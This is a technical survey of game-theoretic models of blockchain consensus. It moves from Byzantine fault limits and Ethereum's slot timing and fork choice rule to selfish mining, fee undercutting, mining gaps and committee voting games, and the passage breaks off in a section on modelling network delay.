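# Game-theoretic models of blockchain consensus: from fault assumptions to dynamic games played slot by slot

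## What do consensus protocols ask of their participants, and what makes that a game?

A blockchain is a record of transactions, grouped into blocks, that many computers store and extend together with no owner. A consensus protocol is the set of rules they use to agree on the next block. Computer scientists first analysed these protocols by dividing participants into those who follow the rules and those who break them, and asking how many rule-breakers a protocol can tolerate. But participants in a public blockchain are mostly strangers working for money, so game theorists ask whether following the rules pays, given what everyone else is doing. They model the protocol as a game in which participants take turns, each trying to maximise its own earnings. Ethereum has become a common test case because what a participant earns there depends heavily on what later participants do.

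### What has to be agreed

Anyone can copy a digital file, so a buyer could send the same digital coin to two sellers. A bank prevents this double spending by keeping the only ledger. Without a bank, the participants must agree among themselves on which payment came first. A blockchain records that order in a series of blocks, each containing a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.

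Pavloff (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness*, names two properties that a sound blockchain needs. Safety means that no two conflicting blocks both become permanent. Liveness means that new reliable blocks keep coming. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a chain that never grows is safe, and a chain that immediately accepts every block, including conflicting ones, is live.

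A simple vote among the computers would not work, because one person can pose as thousands (a Sybil attack). Voting power must therefore depend on something scarce. In Bitcoin, which uses proof-of-work, this is computing power. Participants called miners try different values for a throwaway number in their block until the block's hash begins with a required number of zeros. Requiring more zeros means more tries on average, and Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty so that a block appears roughly every ten minutes. Under proof-of-stake, which Ethereum adopted in September 2022, the scarce resource is money. A participant locks up coins, called a stake, to become a validator, who may propose blocks and vote on them with a weight proportional to that stake.

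Forks arise because blocks take time to spread through the network. Two miners may each find a block before hearing of the other's, and both blocks then name the same parent. Proof-of-stake removes this race by giving each turn to a single proposer, but a proposer may still build on an older block, either because the latest one arrived late or on purpose. The chain then becomes a tree, and the protocol needs a fork choice rule to pick the branch that counts, called the canonical chain. Bitcoin follows the longest branch, and its users customarily wait until six more blocks sit on top of a payment before they trust it. Ethereum instead chooses a branch by counting votes.

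### Twelve seconds of Ethereum

Ethereum divides time into twelve-second slots. A pseudo-random draw, which everyone can compute a little in advance, assigns one validator as proposer and a committee of others as attesters for each slot. eth2book's *Part 3*, Benjamin Edgington's annotated edition of the Ethereum specification, describes each slot as three four-second windows.

At second 0, the proposer applies the fork choice rule to find the head of the chain, then builds a block on it and publishes the block. The block contains transactions and the votes of earlier attesters that no block on that branch has yet included. Within four seconds, the block must cross the network and every attester's computer must check its transactions. At second 4, the attesters publish their attestations, each a vote for the block the attester takes to be the head. *Deep Diving Attestations* explains that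 an attester that has received no block by then votes for the previous slot's block. Over the next four seconds, some committee members, called aggregators, collect the votes into bundles. They broadcast the bundles at second 8, leaving four seconds for the bundles to reach the next proposer, who starts the cycle again at second 12.

The relay works well in practice. *Validating the Next-Block Attestation Proxy* (ethPandaOps, 2026) found that the next block carries the votes of 99.9% of validators on average, and more than 99.4% at the fifth percentile.

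A slower process running alongside this one makes blocks final. Thirty-two slots make an epoch, and each validator attests once per epoch. The attestation also includes a vote for a checkpoint, which is a block at an epoch boundary. Once validators with two thirds of the stake have backed successive checkpoints, the earlier one becomes final. That takes about thirteen minutes. Forking games concern the blocks at the tip of the chain, which are not yet final.

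These times were still in force at the start of December 2026, but a planned upgrade, Glamsterdam, would move the deadlines. It went live on Sepolia, a test network, on 6 October, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements*. The Foundation then postponed the launch on a second test network, Hoodi, and Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reported the new date of 15 December. The main network had no launch date. The draft rules in Ethereum's *Gloas -- Honest Validator* put attestations at 25% of the slot (second 3) and aggregates at 50% (second 6). They also add a vote at second 9, in which a separate committee reports whether the block's transactions have arrived. The upgrade would allow a specialised builder to deliver those transactions after the proposer's block, and attesters would no longer have to check them before voting,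 according to Ethereum's *ePBS Testing Scenarios (EIP-7732 / Gloas)*.

Slots would still last twelve seconds under Glamsterdam. The draft *EIP-8198* (Beekhuizen, Monnot and Busa, 2026) would shorten them to ten in a later upgrade, with deadlines still set as fractions of the slot. This changes little for a model that measures time in slots rather than seconds. The extra committee matters more because it adds a move to the game.

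### Counting votes in a tree

Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, in *Incentive Compatibility of Ethereum’s PoS Consensus Protocol*, set out the fork choice rule in three steps. Keep only the latest vote of each attester. Credit that vote to the block it names and to every ancestor of that block. Then start at the root of the tree and, at each fork, step to the child with the greater weight, until you reach a block with no children. That block is the head. (The real protocol starts from a recent checkpoint and weighs votes by stake. Giving every validator one vote, as Pavloff and colleagues do, makes the arithmetic easier.)

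Suppose 100 attesters vote in each slot, and after five slots with bad connections the tree looks like this:

| Block | Slot | Built on | Latest votes for it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | root | 120 | 500 |
| B | 2 | A | 100 | 260 |
| C | 3 | A | 120 | 120 |
| D | 4 | B | 90 | 90 |
| E | 5 | B | 70 | 70 |

Block B's weight is 260, the sum of its own 100 votes and the 90 and 70 votes for its children, D and E. At A, the rule chooses B over C, which has 120 votes. At B, it chooses D over E and stops at D. More attesters voted directly for C than for D, but C loses at the first fork because votes for D and E also count for B.

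Ethereum has since added a term to this sum, the proposer boost, to counter a balancing attack that researchers described in 2020. In this attack, an adversary who controls two proposers in a row creates a fork, then releases a few votes at a time to one half of the network or the other to keep the two branches tied. Honest attesters remain split, and nothing becomes final. With the boost, a block that arrives in the first four seconds of its slot receives extra weight equal to a fraction ρ of one slot's votes until the slot ends. The value of ρ is now 0.4, or 40 votes in a committee of 100. An honest proposer can thus break a tie by choosing a branch.

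The boost also gives a proposer a new choice, which eth2book illustrates with a late block. Suppose everyone agrees on block P in slot 10. The proposer of slot 11 builds block L on P but publishes it well after second 4, so only 10 attesters vote for L and the other 90 vote for P. The proposer of slot 12 ignores L, builds block N on P, and publishes it on time.

| Moment | Weight of L | Weight of N | Head |
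|---|---|---|---|
| End of slot 11 | 10 | no block yet | L |
| Slot 12, N arrives on time | 10 | 0 + 40 | N |
| Slot 12, after the attesters vote | 10 | 100 + 40 | N |
| Start of slot 13, boost gone | 10 | 100 | N |

The votes for P give neither N nor L an advantage, since P is the parent of both. Without the boost, N would have a weight of 0 against L's 10, the attesters of slot 12 would vote for L, and N would drop out of the chain. With the boost, N leads long enough to collect real votes. If those votes had all gone missing, N would have fallen back to 0 at the start of slot 13 and L would have become the head again, because the boost by itself moves the head for only one slot.

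Replacing the end of the canonical chain in this way is a reorg. A block that came on time normally has close to 100 votes, so 40 extra votes cannot dislodge it. The choice of ρ is still a compromise. Setting it too high makes it easier for a proposer to throw out a block after seeing it (an ex-post reorg), while setting it too low makes it easier for an adversary to prepare a hidden branch in advance and use it against the next honest block (an ex-ante reorg). The boost also does not shrink when validators go offline, so if only 40% of them voted, it would equal all the votes cast in a slot and proposers could reorg at will. When the boost was being introduced in May 2022, about half of the network's computers applied it and half did not. This caused a fork, and the chain lost seven blocks in one reorg.

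### Honest, Byzantine, and the limit of one third

In distributed computing, an honest participant runs the protocol as written, even if it could gain by deviating. A Byzantine participant may do anything, including crashing, staying silent, or colluding with others to send contradictory votes. The term comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) and does not imply malice. According to eth2book, a computer whose clock is more than four seconds off counts as Byzantine for Ethereum's fork choice.

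How many Byzantine participants can a voting protocol stand? Let there be *n* participants, *f* of them Byzantine. Those *f* may never vote, so a protocol that insists on more than *n* − *f* votes may wait for ever. Liveness therefore requires that *n* − *f* votes be enough. Now imagine that two conflicting blocks each collect that many. Together they have 2(*n* − *f*) votes from only *n* voters, so at least *n* − 2*f* participants voted for both. Honest participants never do that. Safety thus holds if the overlap is too large to consist of Byzantine voters alone:

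*n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

Fewer than one third may be Byzantine. This is where the two-thirds threshold for Ethereum's checkpoints comes from, with stake in place of heads.

A better counting rule would not help. Suppose there are three participants, one of them Byzantine, and messages between the two honest ones are delayed. Each honest participant hears only from the Byzantine one and cannot tell whether the other honest one has crashed. Each must decide anyway to keep the chain going, so the Byzantine participant can lead them to different decisions by sending them conflicting messages.

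The argument depends on messages getting stuck, so the limit belongs to a particular assumption about the network. Researchers work with three:

- Under synchrony, every message arrives within a known time bound. Silence past the bound proves that the sender failed, and with signed messages some protocols then tolerate more than a third of Byzantine participants.
- Under partial synchrony, also called eventual synchrony, messages may suffer any delay until some unknown moment, and arrive within a bound from then on. The one-third limit applies here. A protocol should stay safe throughout and recover its liveness after that moment.
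- Under asynchrony, every message arrives eventually but no bound ever holds. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee a decision if even one participant may crash.

Ethereum combines the first two. Its four-second windows make sense only if messages usually arrive within four seconds, but the checkpoint votes should keep final blocks safe even when messages take longer. In a game, these assumptions also matter because delay determines what a player has seen when its turn comes.

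### From faults to payoffs

Neither label fits a validator that follows the protocol for a year and then notices that discarding a late block would earn more. Such a validator is rational, meaning that it deviates exactly when doing so raises its own payoff, and predicting its behaviour requires modelling the protocol as a game.

A game has players, and at each turn the player who moves chooses an action. A player's information is what it knows about earlier moves when it chooses. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that never arise. The payoff is what the player ends up with. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. A protocol is incentive-compatible when following it is a Nash equilibrium.

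In a small example with invented payoffs, two proposers hold successive slots. The first publishes its block either promptly or late, and waiting lets it include transactions that would otherwise go to the second. If the block is late, the second proposer sees this and either builds on it or discards it. If the first publishes promptly, each earns 4. If the first is late and the second builds on its block, they earn 6 and 3. If the second discards the late block, only one of the two blocks survives, and an unreliable connection makes either equally likely to be the one. The first then earns 6 or nothing, for an average of 3, and the second earns 4 or nothing, for an average of 2.

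This game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the first proposer publishes late and the second builds on the block. In the other, the second proposer plans to discard any late block, so the first publishes promptly, preferring a sure 4 to an average of 3. The threat to discard is not credible, because if a late block did appear, the second proposer would earn 3 by building on it and only 2 by discarding it. The equilibrium survives only because the first proposer publishes promptly, so the second never has to carry out the threat.

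Subgame perfection rules such cases out. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including moves the players never expected. In a short game, we can find one by working backwards from the last move, choosing each player's best move given how later players will respond. Here the second proposer's best move is to build, so the first publishes late.

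The answer depends on the probability *p* that the second proposer's block wins the coin toss. Discarding earns the second proposer 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 when *p* exceeds three quarters. The threat is then credible, and in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first proposer publishes promptly. A proposer boost that reliably lifts a timely block over a late one raises *p*, so a detail of how votes are counted can reverse the prediction.

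The players in this example meet only once. In a repeated game, the same players go through the same stage many times, like two shops that set their prices every month, and each can punish the other later for what it does now. Ethereum's slots look similar because they all have the same form, but the players change from slot to slot. With a million validators of equal stake, roughly the number Pavloff and colleagues give for Ethereum, a validator waits about 139 days on average between turns as proposer. In their model each player moves only once, so a game of *n* slots with *a* attesters per slot has *n* proposers and *na* attesters. The game is still dynamic, because players move in sequence and react to earlier moves. But a proposer who discards a block need not fear retaliation from that block's proposer, who may not propose again for months. The risk is that the next proposer, a different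 player, will find it more profitable to discard its block than to build on it.

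## How did miners and validators come to be modelled as strategic players?

The one-third limit takes the number of rule-breakers as given. That is reasonable for hardware failures, which strike computers more or less independently, but not for deviations motivated by profit. If one validator can profit by discarding a late block, so can every validator in the same position, and the number of deviators can jump from none to nearly all. The Byzantine label is also too broad, because it covers behaviour that hardly anyone working for money would choose, such as destroying one's own stake for nothing.

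Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues proposed a mixture in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), three years before the first description of Bitcoin. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational, where an altruistic participant is what distributed computing calls honest. Their test case was a backup service in which users' computers store one another's files. A rational user would happily have its own files stored while deleting everyone else's. The model limits how many participants may be Byzantine but sets no limit on how many may be rational, so the designer cannot count on goodwill. The protocol has to survive the worst that the Byzantine participants can do, and following it has to be the best choice for each rational participant. Participants who collude count as Byzantine here, so the rational ones only ever deviate alone. (Equilibrium concepts that resist coalitions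 came into use as well.)

The early blockchain games each included only part of this mixture. Some had one rational miner playing against altruistic miners, and others treated every player as rational. Games with both rational and Byzantine players came only later.

### Hiding a block

In Bitcoin's first years, most people assumed that a minority of miners could do no better than follow the rules. A miner with 10% of the computing power would find 10% of the blocks, and joining a pool, a group that mines together and shares its income, would only make the miner's income steadier. Eyal and Sirer's *Majority is not Enough* (2013) showed that a large enough pool can earn more than its share by hiding blocks, a strategy known as selfish mining.

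Their game has one strategic player, a pool with a share α of all computing power. Everyone else mines honestly. The pool chooses which branch to extend and when to publish what it finds, and it maximises its long-run share of the blocks in the canonical chain. Every block pays the same, and the game has no end. The pool plays as follows:

- If the others find the next block, the pool accepts it and mines on top of it.
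- If the pool finds the next block, it keeps the block secret and mines on top of it.
- If the others then find a block too, the pool publishes its own at once, and two branches of equal length compete. The pool extends its own block. So does a fraction γ of the honest miners, those who heard of the pool's block first. Whoever finds the next block settles the race.
- If the pool instead finds a second block before the others find one, it is two ahead. It keeps mining in secret and reveals one block for each block the others find. When its lead falls to one, it publishes everything, and the others abandon their shorter branch.

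Take a pool with 40% of the power and the worst case for it, γ = 0, in which no honest miner ever helps it in a race. Out of 1,000 fresh starts, the average results are these:

| Course of events | Times | Pool's blocks in the chain | Others' blocks in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others find the first block | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Pool hides a block, others catch up, pool wins the race | 96 | 192 | 0 |
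| Pool hides a block, others catch up, others win the race | 144 | 0 | 288 |
| Pool finds the first two blocks | 160 | 640 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 832 | 888 |

In the fourth case the pool earns four blocks on average: the two it starts with and two more that it finds before its lead falls to one block. In total, the pool gets 832 of the 1,720 blocks in the chain, or 48%, with 40% of the mining power. The strategy wastes 144 of the pool's blocks but 576 of the others'.

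At first, the pool collects fewer blocks per hour than it would by mining honestly. It profits only after Bitcoin, which adjusts its mining difficulty about every two weeks, lowers the difficulty because the chain has slowed. The chain then grows by one block every ten minutes again, and the pool mines a larger share of the blocks.

Withholding beats honest mining when

(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ) < α < 1/2.

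The threshold is one third when γ = 0 and one quarter when γ = 1/2, and a pool of any size gains when γ = 1. A pool with 30% of the power would earn only 27% of the blocks at γ = 0 but 33% at γ = 1/2. Eyal and Sirer feared that γ could come close to 1 in practice, because a pool can place cheap computers across the network to listen for rival blocks and release its own as soon as one appears. As a remedy, they suggested that honest miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which fixes γ at 1/2.

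This best-response result shows that honest mining is not a Nash equilibrium once some pool exceeds the threshold, but it does not settle what happens when several pools withhold blocks from each other. Eyal and Sirer also argued that other miners would join a successful selfish pool until it held a majority, since each member's income rises with the pool's size. Yet they reported that in 2013 some pools already held more than a quarter of the mining power, and at times more than a third, and that all known pools had followed the protocol. The model may omit something that pool operators care about, such as the price of the coins they earn.

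### How small must a miner be?

In *Blockchain Mining Games*, Kiayias and colleagues (2016) instead looked for the shares of computing power at which honest mining is an equilibrium. They modelled mining as a stochastic game, which is a dynamic game whose state changes partly by chance. Here the state is the tree of blocks. At each step, every miner picks a block to build on, and one wins at random, with probability equal to its share of computing power. Each miner tries to maximise its long-run fraction of the blocks that earn a reward.

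To test for an equilibrium, let every miner but one play honestly. The honest miners then behave like a single opponent, and after a fork only two numbers matter, the length *a* of the strategic miner's branch and the length *b* of the honest one. A strategic miner with a share *p* below one half that never gives up will eventually get ahead with probability

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1 + *b* − *a*).

In the simpler variant, miners publish every block immediately, so a miner can deviate only by ignoring someone else's new block and trying to replace it, starting from *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A miner with 30% of the mining power succeeds 18% of the time if it never gives up, and one with 42% succeeds 52% of the time. Honest mining is a best response exactly when the miner would rather give up in this starting position, because then longer forks never develop. Kiayias and colleagues proved that honest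 mining is an equilibrium if no miner has more than 36.1% of the power, but not if a miner has at least 45.5%. They computed a threshold of about 42%.

The exact border depends on when the strategic miner must abandon a losing branch. If the miner must give up once the honest branch is three blocks long, the computed border is 45.4%. With a limit of ten blocks it is 42.2%, and with no limit it is 41.8%.

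In the other variant, miners may withhold blocks, but everyone learns at once that a withheld block exists. This is unrealistic, but it removes the need to model what each miner suspects about the others' hidden blocks. It does not affect the threshold, since honest miners ignore a block they cannot build on. Honest mining is an equilibrium in this variant up to at least 30.8% of total mining power. A numerical method by Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar had already placed the threshold below 33%. Withholding blocks therefore lowers the threshold from about 42% to somewhat under a third. The paper left open what the equilibria look like above these thresholds.

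### Fees that are worth stealing

All of this assumes that every block is worth the same. Bitcoin pays miners mostly in new coins, a fixed amount per block, but that amount halves roughly every four years and will eventually reach zero. Miners will then earn only transaction fees, which accumulate while everyone waits for the next block. A block that took half an hour to find holds far more in fees than one that took a minute.

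In *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward*, Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016) describe a case where the latest block has collected 100 coins in fees and another 5 coins in fees have arrived since. A miner can follow the protocol and extend that block, collecting 5 coins and leaving no fees unclaimed. It can instead build a rival block on the same parent, which makes all 105 coins available again, and take 55 while leaving 50 unclaimed.

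The forking miner leaves some coins unclaimed to give others a reason to build on the rival block. When two branches are equally long, Bitcoin's standard software extends the block it saw first, which here is the rich one. But a miner loses nothing by choosing the other branch, and in this case the rival leaves 50 coins to collect while the rich block leaves only 5. Carlsten and colleagues call miners who break ties this way "petty compliant", since they otherwise follow the rules. If such miners hold a fraction *q* of the mining power, forking earns 55*q* on average and extending earns 5, so forking earns more when *q* exceeds one eleventh. Deliberately replacing a rich block with one that takes less is called undercutting.

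The 100-coin block is an extreme case. To find out when undercutting pays in general, measure fees in units of what arrives in an average block interval. A miner that always extends the chain earns 1 on average. An undercutter compares the fees waiting on top of the latest block with the fees inside it, and goes for the larger amount. Both amounts follow the same exponential distribution, so each option contributes 3/4 to the average income, but the forking part is lost whenever the next block comes from a miner who sticks to the older branch. If such loyal miners hold a fraction *y* of the power, the undercutter earns

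3/4 + (1 − *y*) · 3/4,

which is more than 1 when *y* is below two thirds. So even a majority of loyal miners does not prevent undercutting. It takes two thirds.

Undercutters can themselves be undercut. If everyone takes half of the available fees, a miner does best by taking slightly less than half, which gives the others a reason to take even less. Carlsten and colleagues ran simulations in which miners learned from past earnings which strategies to use. With very many small miners, the strategy that took the smallest fraction won. With eight large miners, the undercutting stopped at a larger fraction, because a miner with an eighth of the power often finds two blocks in a row and so protects its first block from being undercut.

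The downward race does have a resting point if miners may vary the fraction they take. In the equilibrium that Carlsten and colleagues constructed, a miner facing *x* units of available fees takes

- all of them, if *x* is at most some small constant *y*;
- −*W*(−*y* e^(*x* − 2*y*)), if *x* lies between *y* and 2*y* − ln *y* − 1, where *W* is the Lambert function, the inverse of *w* e^*w*;
- exactly 1, if *x* is larger.

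(This *y* is a new constant, at most about 0.2, and has nothing to do with the loyal miners.) For *y* = 0.1 the rule gives these amounts:

| Fees available | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees taken | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

A miner who finds an average interval's worth of fees takes less than a third of them. Taking more would not increase the miner's expected earnings, because it raises the risk of losing the block. The unclaimed fees accumulate, and the backlog of unprocessed transactions grows with the square root of time. In one simulation, this strategy started with a weight of 0.01% and became the strongest.

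The equilibrium assumes that every miner is so small that it cares only about the block it is working on, and that nobody forks from further back than the parent of the latest block. The model also lets a block hold any number of transactions, but in July 2016, 702 of the last 1,000 Bitcoin blocks were full. When blocks are full, a miner who extends the chain can collect fees from transactions that did not fit earlier, and so has less reason to fork the chain to take fees from an existing block. Carlsten and colleagues expected limits on block size to reduce undercutting but not eliminate it, and pointed out that the fees in those full blocks still varied by more than half their average.

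Fees also make selfish mining more profitable. A miner can hide a block that holds few fees, since the miner has little to lose, and immediately publish one that holds many. This strategy beats honest mining for a miner of any size, however poorly connected. A miner with a third of the mining power and γ = 0, who would only break even with ordinary selfish mining, earns about 38% of the fees. The strategy is profitable from the start, before the difficulty adjusts.

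### Waiting for the pot to fill

Miners can also deviate from the rules in a smaller way, by switching their machines off for a while. Right after a block has collected all the fees, mining costs electricity and can earn nothing. If a machine provides 1% of the network's power and its electricity for one block interval costs 0.2% of the fees that arrive in that time, mining becomes profitable only once 20% of an interval's fees have accumulated, which takes two minutes in Bitcoin. Carlsten and colleagues called this idle time a mining gap and assumed that all miners would restart at the same time.

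*The Gap Game* (Tsabary and Eyal, 2018) models the time at which miners start their machines as a strategic choice. Each player owns some of 128 identical machines and decides in advance how long after a block appears to turn on each one. The reward has a fixed part and a part that grows steadily with time. Each machine costs money to own, even when it is off, and more to run. Each block is a separate one-shot game in which each player maximises its expected profit. The formulas are too complex to solve by hand, so Tsabary and Eyal used a computer to improve one start time after another until no player could gain by changing its start times, up to numerical precision.

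Large miners waited longer than small ones before starting. In one case, where the fixed reward was twice the average fees and all costs were running costs, a miner with half of the machines waited 45% of a block interval, one with a quarter waited 26%, and two with an eighth each waited 16%. A large miner will probably win the block even if it starts late to save electricity, while a small miner that does so gives up much of its already small chance. Miners could also raise their profits by merging, since a single large owner does not compete with itself to start early.

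The gaps weaken Bitcoin's protection because an attacker only has to outpace the machines that are running. In the most extreme case, with two miners, high running costs and a low fixed reward, only about 10% of the honest mining power was effectively in use. A fixed reward about six times the average fees was enough to prevent gaps in all the cases studied. Bitcoin's fixed reward was about 12.5 times the average fees in 2018, and Tsabary and Eyal expected this ratio to fall below six within a decade.

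However, *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) points out that the gap game does not carry over leftover fees from one round to the next. Tsabary and Eyal do include the average leftover in the fixed reward, and their simulations with fluctuating leftovers gave matching profits. But a player in their game cannot leave fees behind to influence the next miner, which is what an undercutting miner does. One proposed remedy addresses the cause of both mining gaps and undercutting. According to *Capital Costs Protect the Network*, Budinský and colleagues would pass part of each block's fees to the miners of later blocks, so that the reward hardly depends on when a block arrives.

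### Following the others

The models described so far treat the value of a mined coin as fixed, or count blocks and ignore value. *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019) makes that value depend on what the other miners do. A reward is worth its full price if everyone extends the branch it is on, and nothing if nobody does.

The players in this game are all rational miners, and each chooses which earlier block to extend. A miner stays in the game until a random moment when it needs money, then sells all its coins to a newcomer who takes its place. The coins from a block are then worth *G*(*K*), where *K* is the number of miners active at that time on the chain containing the block. *G* rises with *K*, and *G*(1) = 0 because a single miner cannot form a consensus. Biais and colleagues looked for Markov perfect equilibria, which are subgame-perfect equilibria whose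 strategies depend only on the current state. The state here is the tree of blocks and a random public signal that has no meaning in itself.

Suppose there are ten miners and *G*(*K*) = *K* − 1. If the other nine extend the longest chain, a block there is worth 9 to the tenth miner, and a block on a branch it mines alone is worth 0. Following the longest chain is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives every miner the highest possible payoff. The "folk theorem" of the title is the common belief that miners will follow the longest chain, not the theorem about repeated games with the same name.

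But the same argument works for a chain that isn't the longest. If the tenth miner expects the other nine to jump back three blocks and start a new branch, then a block on the new branch is worth 9, and a block on the old one is worth 0. Jumping is the best reply, and since every miner reasons this way, they all jump, as expected. A meaningless signal can set off such a jump if everyone expects the others to react to it.

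Forks of this kind end quickly because everyone moves together. For a fork to last, some miners must prefer to stay behind, and in this model the rewards they have saved on their branch can make them do so. Suppose seven miners work on a branch where coins are worth 6, and three work on another where coins are worth 2. One of the three holds the rewards of ten blocks on the small branch and expects to find just one more block before it has to sell. If it moves, its next block will be worth 7 instead of 2, a gain of 5. But only two miners will remain on the small branch, so each of its ten saved rewards will fall from 2 to 1, a loss of 10. The loss is larger than the gain, so the miner stays. Biais and colleagues call this force vested interest. It affects only miners large enough to change the value of a branch, and it is stronger for those who will sell soon.

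Miners faced this coordination problem in March 2013, when a faulty software update split Bitcoin into two branches. The branch of the new version, 0.8, was longer and had more computing power behind it, so by the longest-chain rule it should have won. The developers nevertheless settled on the older version, 0.7. BTC Guild, one of the largest pools, moved back to it and gave up the rewards it had earned on the other branch, and the rest followed. The split lasted about eight hours, more than 24 blocks dropped out of the chain, and the price of a bitcoin fell by about 25% while miners were divided. The incident fits the view that the longest-chain rule is a convention that miners follow as long as they expect others to, although a single case does not test the model. Ethereum's split in 2016 was permanent, and the two branches became separate currencies, Ethereum and Ethereum Classic.

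The payoffs also explain why selfish mining does not appear in this game. Difficulty is constant in the basic version, so destroying another miner's block does not make one's own blocks more frequent or more valuable. Eyal and Sirer's pool instead maximises its share of the chain, so it gains whenever another miner loses a block. The constant-difficulty payoff of Biais and colleagues applies to the days before a difficulty adjustment, when withholding blocks loses money, and the share-based payoff applies to the weeks after it.

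### Paying members to check

Some blockchains replace the race between miners with a committee that votes on one proposed block at a time, and a block with enough votes is accepted for good. Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2020) studied such a committee, with rational and Byzantine members, in *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains*. A rational member decides whether to check that the block is valid, which takes effort, and whether to vote for it. It earns a reward if the committee accepts a block, but suffers a loss if that block is invalid. Byzantine members want to do as much damage as possible, and members do not know who is Byzantine. If a proposal fails, another proposer gets a turn.

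The difficulty is that nobody wants to pay for a check that changes nothing. Suppose a committee has ten members, three of them Byzantine, and seven votes are needed. The Byzantine members vote only for invalid blocks, and 30% of the proposals are invalid. For a rational member, checking costs 1, voting costs 0.1, the reward for having voted for an accepted block is 5, and the loss from an invalid one is 50. (These numbers are invented, and the example looks at one round only.)

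Now let four of the seven rational members check and vote only for valid blocks, while the other three vote without looking. A valid block gets exactly seven votes and passes. An invalid one gets three Byzantine votes and three careless ones, one short of what it needs. Each of the four checkers is therefore pivotal, meaning that its decision alone can change the outcome:

- If a checker keeps checking, it earns 0.7 × 4.9 − 1, or about 2.4 on average.
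- If it votes without checking, every invalid block passes, and it loses about 10 on average.
- If it stays away, no block passes, and it earns nothing.

So the checkers keep checking. The three careless members earn about 3.4 each and have no reason to change either, since invalid blocks fail without their help. This is the good equilibrium. If a fifth member began to check, none of the five would be pivotal, and each would be tempted to stop. The members must also agree on who checks, since everyone would rather be one of the careless three.

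The same committee has a bad equilibrium in which no rational member votes. One more vote would not bring a block to the required seven, so a member who cast it would only lose 0.1, and the chain stops growing. Lowering the requirement to three votes would fix this, but the Byzantine members could then pass any invalid block by themselves.

Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues derived these outcomes for the general case. Invalid blocks pass in equilibrium when the required number of votes is too low relative to the number of Byzantine members. When the required number is high, the members may fail to coordinate, so that no block is ever accepted. If the loss from accepting an invalid block is large enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the committee accepts exactly the valid blocks. A protocol that is safe and live with seven honest members can fail when those seven are rational instead,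 even though the number of Byzantine members is the same.

### What changes when turns have a schedule

In 2019, Biais and colleagues wrote that no major fully decentralised blockchain used proof-of-stake. Ethereum's switch to it three years later invalidated several assumptions behind the mining games.

Selfish mining works by making others waste computing power, and it pays because the difficulty then falls. In Ethereum a proposer spends next to nothing on producing a block, and its turn comes at a fixed time. Removing someone's block from the chain takes away that proposer's income, but it does not bring the next turn any closer for anyone. A proposer that wants to profit from a reorg must therefore find something in the discarded block that it can collect itself, such as fees or the votes of earlier attesters. (Owners of many validators have further options, because they can see in advance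 when they will hold several slots in a row.)

That brings Ethereum closer to Bitcoin without new coins, where miners' only reason to deviate was to steal fees. Pavloff and colleagues nevertheless hold that the results on fee-only mining do not apply to Ethereum, because it pays no fixed block reward and has attesters. The first reason is odd, because the lack of a fixed reward is what makes undercutting attractive. The second is much stronger. In Bitcoin a rival block needs only the next miner to prefer it, and leaving 50 coins of fees unclaimed gives that miner a strong incentive to do so. In Ethereum a whole committee has normally voted for the existing block before the next proposer moves, and the proposer boost is too small to outweigh those votes. Leaving fees for the next proposer does not help, since attesters do not receive them.

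The mining gap has no direct counterpart either, because a validator's computer runs all day at little cost and a slot lasts twelve seconds whether or not a block appears. A proposer may still gain by delaying its block within the slot, since more transactions arrive in the meantime.

Committee games are the closest models to a game about Ethereum in that they include voters. But their committee decides only once, whereas Ethereum's attesters vote on the head of a tree, and later committees can overturn the result until the block becomes final. Pivotal votes also matter much less in Ethereum, because about 31,000 validators vote in each slot and one vote almost never decides the outcome. An attester cares about its vote instead because it earns the full reward only if the block it names is the right one on the chain that survives and the next block includes the vote. Like a miner in March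 2013, it has to work out which branch the others will choose, but it has a few seconds to decide and knows whose turn is next.

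## How does an assumption about message delay become part of a game?

In distributed computing, an assumption about delay describes the network, for example that every message arrives within four seconds. A game instead describes players and what each of them knows when its turn comes, so the modeller has to restate the assumption in terms of who has seen what. Game theorists do this in four ways: they let every message arrive immediately, start the game after the network has recovered, make the network a player, or draw the delays at random.

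### Every message arrives at once

With zero latency, everyone sees each block and vote as soon as its author publishes it. All validators then have the same tree and use the same fork choice rule, so they find the same head. Moves stay hidden only when players act simultaneously, as the attesters of a slot do. Players in a game tree move one at a time, so the modeller puts the attesters in sequence and groups the positions that the next attester cannot tell apart into an information set. A strategy must prescribe the same action at every position in the set. If the first attester may vote for block X or block Y, the second has one information set covering both cases, so its vote cannot depend on the first one's.

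Even when messages arrive quickly, attesters who earn a reward only when they vote with the majority have to guess which block the others will choose. Biais and colleagues found the same coordination problem among miners.

In the simpler mining game of Kiayias and colleagues, miners publish every block immediately and everyone sees it. Eyal and Sirer's game includes delay only through γ, the fraction of honest miners who hear of the pool's block first. For Ethereum, the assumption of no delay is close to the truth on an ordinary day, when almost every vote reaches the next block in time.

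Assuming zero latency rules out accidental delays and forks. A block is late only because its proposer held it back, and a fork appears only because someone chose to build on an older block. The assumption also rules out the balancing attack, which needs one half of the network to see votes before the other half does.

### The game opens after the disturbance

Partial synchrony begins with a period of unlimited message delay. Pavloff and colleagues place this whole period before the first move of their Ethereum game, so the players may start with a block tree of any shape and votes distributed over it in any way. From then on, they can rely on the network.

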